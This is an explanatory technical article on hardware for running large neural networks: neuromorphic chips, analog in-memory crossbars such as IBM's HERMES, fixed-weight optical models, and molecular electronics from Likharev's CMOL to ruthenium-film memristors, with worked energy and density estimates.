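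In a data centre, batching and sparse activity work against each other. Suppose each request needs a random tenth of the weights in a layer. A chip serving one request can leave nine-tenths of them unread. With 100 requests in the batch, the chance that none of them needs a particular weight is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so the chip has to read nearly all the weights. It can still skip some of the arithmetic, but that saves less than skipping the reads would. Spikes also add overhead, because each one needs an address and a route. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that in a dense network where many neurons fire, handling these messages may use up whatever the chip saves by skipping the silent neurons.

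Spiking networks are also harder to train than ordinary ones. The standard method calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the final error, which requires the slope of every neuron's response. A spiking neuron's output stays at 0 as its input grows and then jumps to 1, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. Programmers usually get round this by treating the jump as a smooth ramp during training. That works, but the training program has to follow each neuron through many time steps and store its activity at each one, which takes more memory and time than training an ordinary network of the same size. Most users of neuromorphic chips train their networks on GPUs first. Katti and colleagues regard training, immature software and a shortage of suitable tasks as the main obstacles for Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2.

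Memory size is another limitation. Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and TrueNorth keep their weights in SRAM, which takes up a lot of space. At one byte per weight, two H100s could hold more weights than Hala Point has synapses in its 1,152 chips. A trillion-weight model would need about eight Hala Points, together drawing up to 21 kilowatts. At 4 bits per weight, it would need some 2,200 NorthPole chips but would fit on two Rubins drawing 5 kilowatts. Denser memory that could be placed beside the computing units would narrow this gap more than any improvement in the neurons.

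For these reasons, Katti and colleagues think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to run language models alongside GPUs in data centres soon. They expect the chips to be used in sensors, robots and other devices with limited power. Riaz likewise expects a variety of specialised chips to work with GPUs rather than replace them.

Neuromorphic chips might eventually have a larger role if models learn on the job. GPUs lose the benefit of batching when each copy of a model learns separately, but neuromorphic chips don't have this benefit to lose because they never share weights between users. Loihi and SpiNNaker can also adjust synapses as they run, with rules that use only information available at the synapse. One rule, taken from biology, strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. The chip changes only the synapses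 that were active and doesn't need to send an error signal back through the whole network. But nobody has trained a large language model with such rules, which respond to the order in which two neurons fire and not to the quality of the model's final answer.

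## Memory devices that also compute

In-memory computing replaces the bulky SRAM of neuromorphic chips with small devices that both store a weight and multiply by it. A chip built this way never fetches its weights from elsewhere, so unlike a GPU, it could run efficiently for a single user.

### Multiplying with a grid of wires

A crossbar is a grid in which one set of parallel wires runs across another, with a memory device joining the two wires at each crossing. The device's conductance, the inverse of its resistance, serves as the weight. To multiply, the chip applies the input numbers as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance. Currents that flow into the same column add up, so the total at the end of a column is

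I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

This is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs. Prezioso, Merrikh-Bayat and colleagues (2014), in *Training and Operation of an Integrated Neuromorphic Network Based on Metal-Oxide Memristors*, used inputs of 0.1 volts and conductances of 10 to 100 microsiemens (µS). A two-by-two example with similar values looks like this:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
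| Row 1, at 0.1 volts | 40 µS | 10 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.05 volts | 20 µS | 60 µS |

column A: 0.1 × 40 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 microamps

column B: 0.1 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 microamps

All the currents flow at once, so the grid has done four multiplications and two additions in one step. A 256 × 256 grid does 65,536 multiplications in the same step. Conductances can't be negative, so designers use at least two devices per weight and subtract one current from the other. A weight of −30 µS, for example, can be represented as 20 µS minus 50 µS.

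Prezioso and colleagues built the first neural network on a crossbar of oxide devices with no transistors at the crossings. It had 30 weights and learned to sort images of 3 × 3 pixels into three letters. Ordinary electronics outside the crossbar subtracted the currents and calculated the weight changes.

### How the devices store a weight

A memristor is a device that keeps the resistance it is set to. In an oxide memristor, a thin layer of metal oxide separates two electrodes. A voltage moves the gaps left by missing oxygen atoms, and these gaps can line up into a conducting filament. The opposite voltage breaks the filament.

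Phase-change memory uses an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium. A strong, short pulse of current melts part of the alloy, which then cools too fast to crystallize and so conducts poorly. A weaker, longer pulse lets crystals grow, so the alloy conducts well again.

Ferroelectric materials have a built-in electric polarisation, which a strong voltage can reverse. In a ferroelectric diode, the direction of the polarisation raises or lowers the barrier that electrons must cross. In *Multilevel AlScN Ferroelectric Diode Crossbar Arrays with Sub-200 nm Cells*, Kim, Hu and colleagues (2026) made such diodes from a 10-nanometre layer of aluminium scandium nitride.

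All these devices keep their state without power, as do magnetic memory and some molecular films. Chipmakers such as TSMC and Intel already offer memories of this general type, but Katti and colleagues note that most commercial versions store only one bit per device. Storing a bit takes just two easily distinguished states, while multiplying accurately takes many, each close to its intended value.

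### Why the answers are inexact

Setting a device precisely is difficult because the effect of a pulse depends on the device's existing conductance. In Prezioso and colleagues' devices, one standard pulse added 60 µS to a conductance of 20 µS but only 24 µS to one of 65 µS. Chips therefore write by trial and error, sending a pulse, reading the result and correcting it.

Devices also differ from one another. Kim and colleagues set one ferroelectric diode to eight levels, each with about 1.9 times the current of the one below, and could still tell them apart after 1,000 seconds. But when they put different diodes in the same state, the currents varied by more than the gap between levels. A large grid of these diodes could use eight levels only if the chip checked and corrected every cell.

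Phase-change devices drift after writing. Their conductance falls with time t as

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t ÷ t₀)^−ν

If ν is 0.05, for example, the conductance drops by 11 per cent whenever the time since writing grows tenfold. The chip can correct for the average drift by rescaling its results, but each device drifts at a slightly different rate, so errors still build up.

Rewriting wears the devices out. Prezioso and colleagues' memristors survived at least 5,000 rewrites, which is enough for a chip that loads a new model a few times a year. But in a machine that learns continuously, a weight might change once a minute, and it would then reach 5,000 rewrites in three and a half days.

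Slicing uses several coarse devices in place of one precise device. Two devices with 16 levels each can represent any whole number from 0 to 255 as 16a + b, where a and b are the devices' levels, numbered from 0 to 15. But an error of one level in a changes the result by 16. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues call this noise amplification in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (2026), and find that it gets worse when designers cut a number into many thin slices. Neural networks tolerate such errors better than most scientific calculations do.

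The wires limit the size of the grid. Suppose each device in an N-by-N grid feeds one unit of current into its column. The first segment of the column then carries one unit, the second two and the last N. The heat in each segment grows with the square of its current, so the energy lost grows as N³ for a column and N⁴ for the whole grid, while the number of multiplications grows only as N². Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, think most or all very large crossbars would face losses on this scale. Resistance in the wires also lowers the voltage that reaches distant devices, so they pass too little current.

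Stray currents are a problem when the chip reads a single device, for instance to check what it has just written. Current can leave the selected row through a neighbouring device, pass backwards through a second device and reach the selected column through a third. An N × N grid has (N − 1)² such detours. A transistor at each crossing blocks them but takes up space. A diode also helps, because every detour passes backwards through one device.

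Kim and colleagues tested how far diodes alone could prevent stray currents. They built a 128 × 128 grid and measured 283 of its 16,384 diodes. The typical diode passed about 37 times as much current forwards as backwards, though some passed nearly the same amount both ways. They calculated that the typical ratio is enough to read a grid of about 26 × 26, which has 625 paths for stray current. The full grid has 16,129 such paths and would need diodes roughly a hundred times better. Stray currents matter less during multiplication, because the chip can then drive every row and hold every column at zero volts.

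### The cost of converting signals

Chips store and send results as digital numbers, so a crossbar needs converters at its edges. One circuit turns each input into a voltage or a timed pulse, and another measures the current from each column. Adding 256 products of two 4-bit numbers can give a total as high as 57,600, which takes 16 bits to record exactly. Measuring that finely is slow. A common type of converter uses the current to drive an oscillator and counts its cycles, and it must count twice as long to distinguish twice as many levels.

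Each conversion covers a whole column, so a larger grid does more multiplications per conversion. But larger grids also lose more energy in their wires, so designers have to balance the two. Experimental chips have used up to 512 rows at once.

### IBM's HERMES chip

HERMES is one of the most complete hardware tests of in-memory computing. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes the chip, which has an area of 144 square millimetres and holds 4.19 million weights in 64 crossbars of 256 × 256. Each weight uses four phase-change devices, two for positive values and two for negative.

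The researchers trained three networks in software, adding random errors to the weights so that the networks would learn to tolerate them, and then ran the networks on the chip. One sorted small photographs into ten categories and got 92.81 per cent right, compared with 93.67 per cent in software. Another was slightly worse than its software version at predicting the next character of a text, and the third captioned pictures about as well as its software version. The weights on the chip were about as accurate as digital weights of 3 to 4 bits.

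These are measurements, but the HERMES chip did only part of the work. A separate chip carried results from one layer to the next, and software extracted each picture's features before HERMES generated the caption.

At full use, HERMES does 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its fast mode and 2.48 trillion in its precise mode. The accuracy tests all used the precise mode, in which a multiplication and an addition together take about 0.8 pJ. A fully busy H100 uses about 0.7 pJ for the same work, so HERMES has no energy advantage over a GPU running a large batch. With one user, the H100 also uses about 28 pJ to fetch each 8-bit weight, and HERMES then uses about 1/35 as much energy per weight.

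Whole networks use more energy than these figures suggest, because the digital circuits and the links between crossbars use energy too. One step of the captioning network took 5.24 microjoules. That is about 1.3 picojoules per weight if the step used all 4.08 million of the network's weights, and more if it used fewer.

The larger obstacle is size, since a model with a trillion weights would need about 238,000 HERMES chips. Katti and colleagues think the chip is limited mainly by variation between devices and the low density of weights, and less by its converters. In *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies*, Mehonic, Ielmini and colleagues (2024) warn that methods suited to small, low-power systems might not work for the largest models.

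### Attention and brain imaging

Besides storing fixed weights, a chip running a language model has to compute attention, which creates a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. The model multiplies the new query by the keys of earlier tokens to score how relevant each one is, then adds up their values in proportion to the scores. Keys and values are different in every conversation, so the chip has to write new ones for each token, and a memristor rewritten that often would soon wear out.

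*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that avoids the problem by storing keys and values as charge on small capacitors, in circuits called gain cells. Separate transistors read the charge without draining it. One crossbar holds the keys and another holds the values. The first sends its output to the second as timed pulses, so the chip doesn't have to convert it to digital form. Losses in the wires limit each crossbar to 64 × 64, so the design uses 16 pairs of crossbars to cover the last 1,024 tokens.

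The charge leaks away with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. In a 12-layer model limited only by the speed of these circuits, the oldest keys would lose about 15 per cent of their charge before the chip replaced them. If the rest of the model took 10 milliseconds per token, most of the charge would be gone before the next token. Other kinds of transistor can hold the charge for seconds.

Leroux and colleagues simulated the chip's circuits and the language model that would run on them, but have not built the chip. In the simulation, one attention unit (or head) took 65 nanoseconds and used 6.1 nanojoules per token, two-thirds of it for digital control and routing. A simulated model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, averaged 41.8 per cent on a set of language tests. The public GPT-2 averaged 43.0 per cent, and a software version that the team trained averaged 41.5 per cent.

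An analog circuit that computes attention in memory reportedly uses 70,000 times less energy for that step than an H100 GPU. That ratio depends heavily on how little work the GPU had, since a small model leaves most of it idle. One attention head does about 131,000 multiplications per token, which works out to about 0.05 pJ each for the analog circuit, only about 15 times less than for a fully busy H100. The reported ratio implies that the H100 used more than 3,000 pJ per multiplication, far more than even fetching every number from memory would explain. The saving also applies only to attention, and the rest of the model would need its own efficient hardware.

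In July 2026, a team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a paper in *Science* on a chip that stores data and computes in a single memory array. Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that the chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain in less than half a second, which the team says is 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100. Chik doesn't say which figures the team measured on the chip and which it simulated. The A100 dates from 2020, and a large gain on one medical imaging task is weak evidence of how the chip would perform on language models.

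### Density

The density of a memory depends on its wiring as well as the size of its devices. In *Demonstration of highly scaled AlScN ferroelectric diode memory*, Hu, Cho and colleagues (2025) made ferroelectric diodes 50 nanometres across and calculated a density of 100 million bits per square millimetre from the diodes' size. They measured single diodes and did not build a grid. In Kim and colleagues' grid, the diodes are 200 nanometres across but the wires are 8 micrometres wide, so most of the area is wire. An earlier grid, in *Kilobyte-Scale, Selector-Free, Temperature-Hard AlScN Ferroelectric Diode Crossbar Arrays* (2025), reached 2,500 bits per square millimetre.

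Kim and colleagues also simulated a network with the eight levels they had measured. It sorted photographs with 91.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.2 per cent for ordinary software. But they used the levels of one diode for every weight and left out stray currents and differences between diodes, so they regard the result as the best their grid could achieve.

Conventional flash memory is much denser, storing 28.5 billion bits per square millimetre with 280 layers of cells. The table gives the chip area that different memories would need to store 59 terabytes, the lower estimate for the brain's synapses. The figures for phase-change and oxide memory use the highest densities that the 2025 paper on ferroelectric grids cites, which are for memories built for storage. The figure for HERMES covers the whole chip, at 4 bits per weight.

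| Memory | Billion bits per mm² | Area for 59 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, 280 layers | 28.5 | 170 cm² |
| Phase-change | about 15 | 310 cm² |
| Oxide | about 7 | 670 cm² |
| Ferroelectric diodes (projected) | 0.1 | 4.7 m² |
| HERMES | 0.0001 | 4,000 m² |

Flash could therefore store a brain's worth of synaptic strengths in an area smaller than a paperback cover, but reading them is slow. At a terabit per second, reading all 59 terabytes once would take eight minutes. The brain uses each synapse about every 1.4 seconds on average, so matching that rate would take more than 300 terabit-per-second connections. Flash also writes slowly and wears out.

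Crossbars could in principle combine high density with fast access. Prezioso and colleagues estimated that five stacked grids, with wires 30 nanometres apart, could hold about 2.5 × 10^11 synapses and use 1 watt per square centimetre. At that density, 10^14 synapses would fit on 400 square centimetres and use 400 watts. But twelve years later, the largest programmable crossbar chips stored fewer than 10^8 weights, by Wright and colleagues' count.

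### Building the weights in permanently

Wright and colleagues propose hardware whose weights can't be changed, which they call a physical foundation model. AI companies now train a few very large models and use each for many tasks, so a manufacturer could build one trained model into a chip and sell a new version about once a year.

Fixed weights need much less space than programmable ones. A programmable memory cell can be more than ten times as large as a read-only one, and a chip with fixed weights needs no circuits for writing. Placing the cells closer together shortens the wires, which saves time and energy. Manufacturers could also store fixed weights in a material whose shape or composition no electrical signal can change.

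The start-up Taalas has already made a simple version by building the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3.1 8B into an otherwise digital chip. Wright and colleagues report that it produces around 10,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU, while using about a tenth of the power. The chip still has to move keys and values in and out of rewritable memory.

Their more radical design is a block of glass with the weights written into it as tiny variations in how strongly it bends light. Input numbers enter as laser pulses, and the computation happens as the light passes through. A trillion weights would fit in a tube of glass a millimetre wide and a metre long. They estimate that each pass through the model would take about 100 microjoules, compared with about 1 joule on GPUs. They expect the gap to widen as models grow, because most of the energy goes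 into producing and detecting the light, and a block with a thousand times as many weights needs only about ten times as many inputs and outputs.

Nobody has built such a block. Wright and colleagues warn that their estimates for the surrounding equipment may be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Before making the block, a designer would have to train its trillion weights in a sufficiently accurate simulation of how light moves through the glass, and a single defect might spoil the result.

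The main drawback is that the model can't be corrected or improved after manufacture. An owner who wanted a better model would have to replace the hardware, and a machine that learned on the job would have to store everything it learned somewhere else. Wright and colleagues suggest making a small fraction of the weights adjustable, perhaps with memristors, or placing small programmable networks before and after the fixed part. Small adjustments can often specialise a large model for a new task, but nobody has tried this with fixed hardware on such a scale.

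Analog hardware might also make trained models harder to copy. No two manufactured analog devices are exactly alike, so each copy of a model might need some training of its own. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because what a machine has learned is tied to its particular hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. He thinks it may be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts.

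## Molecular electronics

Molecular electronics uses single molecules, or thin films of them, to switch signals or store data in a circuit. A suitable molecule is a few nanometres long, and chemists can make huge numbers of identical copies at once, whereas a chip factory has to shape every transistor separately. Memristor crossbars built so far hold far too few weights for a large model, so a much smaller device at each crossing would remove one of their main limitations.

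The most explicit plan to match the human cerebral cortex with molecular electronics came from Konstantin Likharev's group at Stony Brook University in New York, between 2003 and 2007. Likharev expected silicon transistors to stop shrinking at around 10 nanometres, because tiny errors in their dimensions would then change their behaviour too much. A molecule between two wires has only one critical dimension, the distance between the wires, which manufacturers can control cheaply through the thickness of a layer. But molecules amplify signals poorly, so he proposed putting them on top of ordinary silicon. He called the combination CMOL, from CMOS and "molecular", and the neural networks built in it CrossNets.

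### Silicon cell bodies and molecular synapses

*CMOL CrossNets*, by Lee, Ma and Likharev, describes a design in which the cell bodies are simple amplifiers in the silicon. A crossbar of nanowires lies above them, with a molecular switch at every crossing. The wires in one layer act as axons, carrying the cells' outputs, and the wires in the other act as dendrites, leading to the cells' inputs. When a switch is on, current passes from the axon to the dendrite.

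A switch is either on or off, but a network needs connections of different strengths, some of them negative. CrossNets therefore use 64 switches per connection. Each cell sends out both its signal and the opposite signal, and has one input that raises its output and one that lowers it. There are four combinations of output and input, and each has its own 4 × 4 square of switches. Half the switches push the receiving cell's output up and half push it down, so a connection can have any of 65 strengths, from −32 to 32. Lee and colleagues considered this enough for more than 99 per cent accuracy.

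The simplest way to train a CrossNet is to train an ordinary network in software, round its weights and write them to the chip. To set one switch, the silicon applies half the switching voltage to one of the switch's two wires and half, with the opposite sign, to the other. Only the switch where those wires cross gets the full voltage. The group reported that CrossNets could learn to restore damaged patterns and classify images, but it had no chip to test this on.

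### A switch that holds one electron

Each switch has a transistor that carries the current and, beside it, a trap that stores the setting. The transistor contains an island, a group of atoms that electrons can reach only by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets them cross a thin insulating barrier. Adding an electron to an island takes energy e²/2C, where e is the electron's charge and C is the island's capacitance. Smaller islands have less capacitance, so they need more energy. Simonian, Likharev and Mayr, in *Design and Simulation of Molecular Nonvolatile Single-Electron Resistive Switches*, calculated a capacitance of 4.5 × 10^-20 farads for the island in a trap molecule that they had designed, which gives

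e²/2C = (1.6 × 10^-19)² ÷ (2 × 4.5 × 10^-20) ≈ 2.8 × 10^-19 joules.

This is about 70 times the thermal energy kT at room temperature. When the voltage is low, electrons don't have enough energy to enter an island this small, so the transistor passes almost no current.

If the voltage across the switch exceeds a threshold, one electron tunnels into the trap and stays there after the voltage drops. The trapped electron's electric field reduces the energy needed to put electrons on the transistor's island, so current can flow. A strong enough voltage in the opposite direction removes the trapped electron and turns the switch off.

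Because tunnelling is random, the voltage determines only how likely the switch is to change in a given time:

rate = Γ₀ × exp(e(V − S) ÷ kT)

Here Γ₀ and S are constants of the switch. At room temperature, raising V from 0.5 to 1 volt multiplies the rate by about 250 million, so writing to one switch does not change the others on the selected wires, which get only half the voltage.

Physicists had already built metal versions of this switch that kept their setting for hours, but only at low temperatures. To work at room temperature, the switch needs islands a few nanometres across, and Likharev's group thought that only chemical synthesis could make them reproducibly. In simulation, the molecule designed by Simonian and colleagues covered about 5 square nanometres and kept its setting for more than three years.

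### Fine wires on coarse silicon

Silicon circuits can't make contacts as closely spaced as the nanowires. Suppose the contact pins that stick up from the silicon are 240 nanometres apart and the wires are 20 nanometres apart. If the wires ran parallel to the rows of pins, all the pins in a row would touch the same wire, and most wires would touch no pin at all. CMOL turns the grid of wires by a small angle α:

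sin α = wire spacing ÷ pin spacing = 20 ÷ 240, so α ≈ 4.8°

Each pin in a row sits one wire further across than the pin before it, so twelve pins reach twelve neighbouring wires. The thirteenth wire connects to the next row of pins. The silicon can therefore reach any switch through two pins, one for each of the switch's wires.

The grid doesn't have to line up precisely with the silicon, because shifting it only changes which wire each pin touches. Manufacturers could therefore use nanoimprint, which stamps very fine lines with a mould but can't place them accurately. By 2007 experimenters had used it to make grids with wires 30 nanometres apart, as Likharev and Strukov report in *Prospects for the Development of Digital CMOL Circuits*.

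### The 2005 estimate

Lee and colleagues based their estimate for a full-size system on wires 3 nanometres wide with gaps of 3 nanometres. At about half that size, electrons would start to leak between neighbouring wires even through a vacuum. The wires repeat every 6 nanometres, so the density of switches is

1 ÷ (6 × 10^-7 cm)² ≈ 2.8 × 10^12 per cm²,

which the paper gives as 10^12. Each cell connects to 2,500 others through 64 switches per connection, or 160,000 switches in all:

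2.8 × 10^12 ÷ 160,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^7 cells per cm²

The paper rounds this to 2 × 10^7, a higher density than the cortex has. Each cell body gets about 6 square micrometres of silicon. At the H100's density, that area has room for almost 600 transistors, which should be plenty for an amplifier.

The wires need about 1 volt, because at much lower voltages heat would flip the switches too often. The speed then depends on how much power the chip may use. At 100 watts per square centimetre, about the limit of ordinary cooling, each crossing may use 3.6 × 10^-11 watts, and the resistance of a switch has to be

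R = V² ÷ P = 1 ÷ (3.6 × 10^-11) ≈ 2.8 × 10^10 ohms.

The delay is the time it takes to charge the wire through this resistance. Each working switch has to charge about 12 nanometres of wire, with a capacitance of 0.3 attofarads (0.3 × 10^-18 farads) per nanometre, or 3.6 attofarads in total. Lee and colleagues round the two figures to 10^10 ohms and 1 attofarad, which gives

RC = 10^10 × 10^-18 = 10^-8 seconds, or 10 nanoseconds.

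By one estimate, CrossNets could be about a million times as fast as biological networks, which implies a delay of about 10 milliseconds for the brain. Without the rounding in that estimate, the CrossNet delay is about 100 nanoseconds, which would make CrossNets 100,000 times as fast.

For the long term, they imagined circuits of 30 × 30 centimetres, slightly too large for one standard silicon wafer. Each would hold about 1.6 × 10^10 cells and 4 × 10^13 connections, which they describe as comparable to the human cortex. Likharev, Mayr and colleagues (2003), in *CrossNets*, had hoped to fit 10^14 synapses on only 10 × 10 centimetres. Each synapse would then have 100 square nanometres, enough for about three switches at the later paper's wire spacing, which is too few for finely graded strengths.

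The 2005 paper gives the power per square centimetre but not the total, which is

900 cm² × 100 watts per cm² = 90 kilowatts.

If its switches had 100 times the resistance, the machine would use 900 watts and run 100 times more slowly, but still at least a thousand times as fast as the brain. Reducing its power use to 20 watts, the same as the brain's, would increase the delay to about half a millisecond, which is still about 20 times shorter than the brain's.

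Charging 3.6 attofarads to 1 volt takes 3.6 × 10^-18 joules, so a connection with 64 switches uses about 0.0002 pJ each time it operates. This estimate leaves out the amplifiers, but it is at least a hundred times less than the brain's 0.03 to 0.3 pJ per synaptic operation. Switches draw current the whole time they are on, however, so the machine is this efficient only if it computes continuously at full speed. If the 900-watt version used each connection as rarely as the brain does, about 0.7 times a second, it would use 33 pJ per operation.

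The molecule that Simonian and colleagues designed would make a slower machine. It passes only about 0.1 picoamps at 2 volts, so its resistance is 2 × 10^13 ohms and the delay is around 70 microseconds, still less than a hundredth of the brain's. Changing a switch is much slower, taking about a hundredth of a second at best. At that rate, setting all 2.5 × 10^15 switches one by one would take 800,000 years, and setting a billion at a time would take seven hours. Lee and colleagues expected a cortex-sized CrossNet to train itself, by interacting with its surroundings, several orders of magnitude faster than a brain does. A CrossNet built with this molecule could hardly learn that much faster, although it could react much faster than a brain.

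Lee and colleagues also gave a more modest example, a chip of about 0.6 square centimetres that would search a 4-megapixel image for any of a thousand known faces. It would use four-layer networks to check every position of the face, finishing in 100 microseconds on about 6 watts. They thought a fast conventional processor would need three hours, though the network sizes they gave imply closer to ten minutes. One of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, at its peak 16-bit speed, would take about 9 milliseconds. Silicon is now fast enough for this job, but it would use tens of thousands of times as much energy as they estimated for their chip.

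### Self-assembly and faulty switches

CMOL relies on self-assembly because nobody could place 10^15 molecules one at a time. Chemists give each molecule an end group that sticks to metal, and the molecules then cover the lower wires by themselves in a layer one molecule thick. Such a layer always has gaps and badly attached molecules, so the circuits have to work despite many faulty switches.

*CMOL* (Likharev, 2007) reviews how many faults different circuits could tolerate. A memory chip could work with 8 to 10 per cent of its switches bad by replacing the worst rows and columns with spares and using error-correcting codes. An adding circuit could tolerate 22 per cent, because the designer can test the switches and route the logic around the bad ones. CrossNets would visibly deteriorate only when about half of the switches were bad. Each cell adds up thousands of small currents, so a few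 missing ones barely change the total. This tolerance is one of the best arguments for using molecules in neural networks.

Putting many molecules at each crossing is another way to reduce errors. Simonian and colleagues simulated a patch of 5 × 5 switch molecules acting as a single switch. Even with 10 per cent of the molecules stuck, the patch passed more than 100 times as much current when on as when off. But the patch covers about 10 × 10 nanometres, while the wires in the 2005 estimate cross in an area of 3 × 3 nanometres. Widening the wires to 10 nanometres to fit the patch would cut the density from 2.8 × 10^12 to 2.5 × 10^11 switches per square centimetre. The estimate depends on having only one or two molecules at each crossing, which is too few to average out errors.

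### Trouble at the contacts

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard made some of the best-known molecular memory devices from rotaxanes, molecules in which a ring can slide along a rod. They attributed the devices' switching to the movement of the ring. According to a review by Konkoli and Wendin (2013), *Toward bio-inspired information processing with networks of nano-scale switching elements*, the switching came instead from gold filaments that the electric field had drawn out of the electrodes, though later work found both effects. In a much-cited 1999 experiment, a layer of molecules passed less current as the voltage rose. Theorists designed logic circuits that relied on this effect, but other researchers could not reproduce the effect.

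Experiments of this kind are hard to interpret because the contact between metal and molecule can affect the results as much as the molecule does. When manufacturers deposit the top electrode, metal atoms tend to drift into the layer beneath and may short-circuit it. With single molecules, nobody can control which atoms touch, so two devices made in the same way can behave very differently. Simonian and colleagues give this as the main reason why so few single-molecule devices work and the working ones vary so much.

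Likharev and Strukov expected the earliest CMOL chips to use metal-oxide switches, which were already more reliable than molecular ones. They expected molecules or some other device to replace these switches by about 2015, when the wires would be 20 nanometres apart. They projected 10^12 switches per square centimetre for 2022 and 2.8 × 10^12 for 2028.

Memristors did switch to metal oxides, but they did not reach the extreme density that was projected. *A CMOL-Like Memristor-CMOS Neuromorphic Chip-Core Demonstrating Stochastic Binary STDP* (Camuñas-Mesa, Vianello and colleagues, 2022) describes a chip with 64 input neurons, 64 output neurons and 4,096 oxide memristors. Before a memristor of this type can work, a pulse of 4 to 5 volts has to form a filament in it. A transistor has to limit the current during the pulse, so each synapse needs its own transistor. The memristors are about 200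 nanometres across, but each synapse takes up 3 × 5 micrometres, which gives fewer than 7 million synapses per square centimetre. That is about 150,000 times below the density projected for the same year. The chip was made for research in an old silicon process, so a newer process could fit synapses more densely, but the extra transistor would still keep each synapse from being as small as a wire crossing.

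The team kept some of the CMOL layout. Straight wires replace the tilted grid, and the contact points between wires and neurons run diagonally, which lets neurons and synapses share compact tiles. The memristors hold intermediate values poorly, so the chip uses them only as on-off switches. When an output neuron fires, the chip turns on each connection from a recently active input with one probability and turns off each of the others with another. Over many repetitions, these random changes substitute for gradual ones. The chip learned to recognise four letters without mistakes, a far simpler task than those a cortex performs.

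### Films with thousands of levels

Research on molecular devices has revived, with films replacing single molecules. In *Linear, symmetric, self-selecting 14-bit molecular memristors*, Sharma, Rath and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore placed a film of a ruthenium compound between the wires of a 64 × 64 crossbar. Each crossing can be set to any of 16,520 conductance levels, slightly more than the 2^14 that 14 bits can represent. Most oxide and phase-change devices offer far fewer usable levels.

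The film's conductance depends on how its molecules share electrons. In the less conductive state, the molecules form pairs in which one has three extra electrons and the other has one. In the more conductive state, each molecule has two extra electrons. Converting the whole film takes microseconds, so a pulse of less than 100 nanoseconds converts only a small share of the molecules. Each of these pulses raises the conductance by about the same amount, and reverse pulses lower it in equally even steps. A single pulse of the right height and length can also set the conductance to a chosen level, whereas most memristors need repeated correction.

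Voltages below 0.83 volts leave the film unchanged, so the crossbar can select one device without a transistor at each crossing. The devices kept their settings for seven months without power and behaved the same after a billion cycles, while Prezioso and colleagues tested their oxide memristors for only 5,000 rewrites.

The final version of *Linear symmetric self-selecting 14-bit kinetic molecular memristors*, published in *Nature* in 2024, gives a signal-to-noise ratio of more than 73 decibels for multiplying a vector by a matrix, which means the errors are about 1/4,500 of the size of the signal. The team used the crossbar to reconstruct an image from the James Webb Space Telescope, 64 values at a time.

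The paper also says that the crossbar uses 460 times less energy than digital computers. This figure is an estimate for a chip that Sharma and colleagues had not built. They took the power of suitable amplifiers and 12-bit converters from other publications and assumed 20 million matrix operations a second:

64 × 64 × 2 × 20 million ÷ 0.040 watts ≈ 4.1 trillion operations per joule

The comparison uses an 18-core Intel processor from about 2014. A busy H100 does 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so the advantage over it is a factor of three. With a more precise converter, the estimate falls to 0.7 trillion operations per joule, half the H100's efficiency. The team measured the accuracy on a circuit board with slow, very precise components, so no single device has yet shown both the accuracy and the energy saving.

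The film compares better with a GPU that serves a single user. An H100 then needs about 55 pJ to fetch each 16-bit weight, while the film needs an estimated 0.5 pJ for a whole multiplication and addition. The crossbar uses only about 5 per cent of that 0.5 pJ, and the amplifiers and converters use the rest.

IISc's announcement, *Neuromorphic platform presents huge leap forward in computing efficiency* (2024), suggested that the technology could let laptops and smartphones train large language models. The platform's crossbar holds 4,096 weights, so a trillion-weight model would need about 244 million crossbars.

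A film of this kind also differs from the single-molecule switch in CrossNets. Lab Manager describes an earlier device by one of the same researchers that had a molecular film 40 nanometres thick. If the conductance depends on how many pairs of molecules have changed state, 16,520 levels require at least 16,520 pairs, and probably many more to keep random variation small. The precision comes from averaging over many molecules, so shrinking the device would eventually eliminate that precision.

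### Work since 2025

In 2025, Pallavi Gaur and colleagues at IISc made 17 related ruthenium compounds to find out how small changes in a molecule affect devices made from it. Their paper, *Encoding adaptive intelligence in molecular matter by design*, reports that one device can act as a memory, a logic gate, an analog processor or a synapse, depending on how the experimenter drives it. They also developed a theory that predicts a device's behaviour from the structure of its molecules, which the field had long lacked. The team was still working on putting the materials on silicon chips.

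Researchers at MIT have made progress on the contact problem, as Zewe (2026) reports in *Turning molecules into reliable electronic devices*. They first make the metal electrodes by ordinary methods, leaving a tiny gap between them, and then add the molecules. Forces that act between surfaces a few nanometres apart pull the top electrode gently onto the molecular layer, so no hot metal atoms land on it. The team made more than a thousand devices with layers less than a nanometre thick, and on average 96 per cent of the devices worked, according to 华侨网's *新制造工艺将分子无损嵌入电子器件* (2026). The devices survived tens of thousands of electrical cycles without getting worse.

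A failure rate of 4 per cent is well within what Likharev thought a memory could tolerate, and far below the limit for CrossNets. But sub-nanometre layers are too thin for the switch that Simonian and colleagues designed, whose trap alone needs a chain of atoms about 5 nanometres long. The method would have to work with longer molecules, and with billions of devices instead of a thousand.

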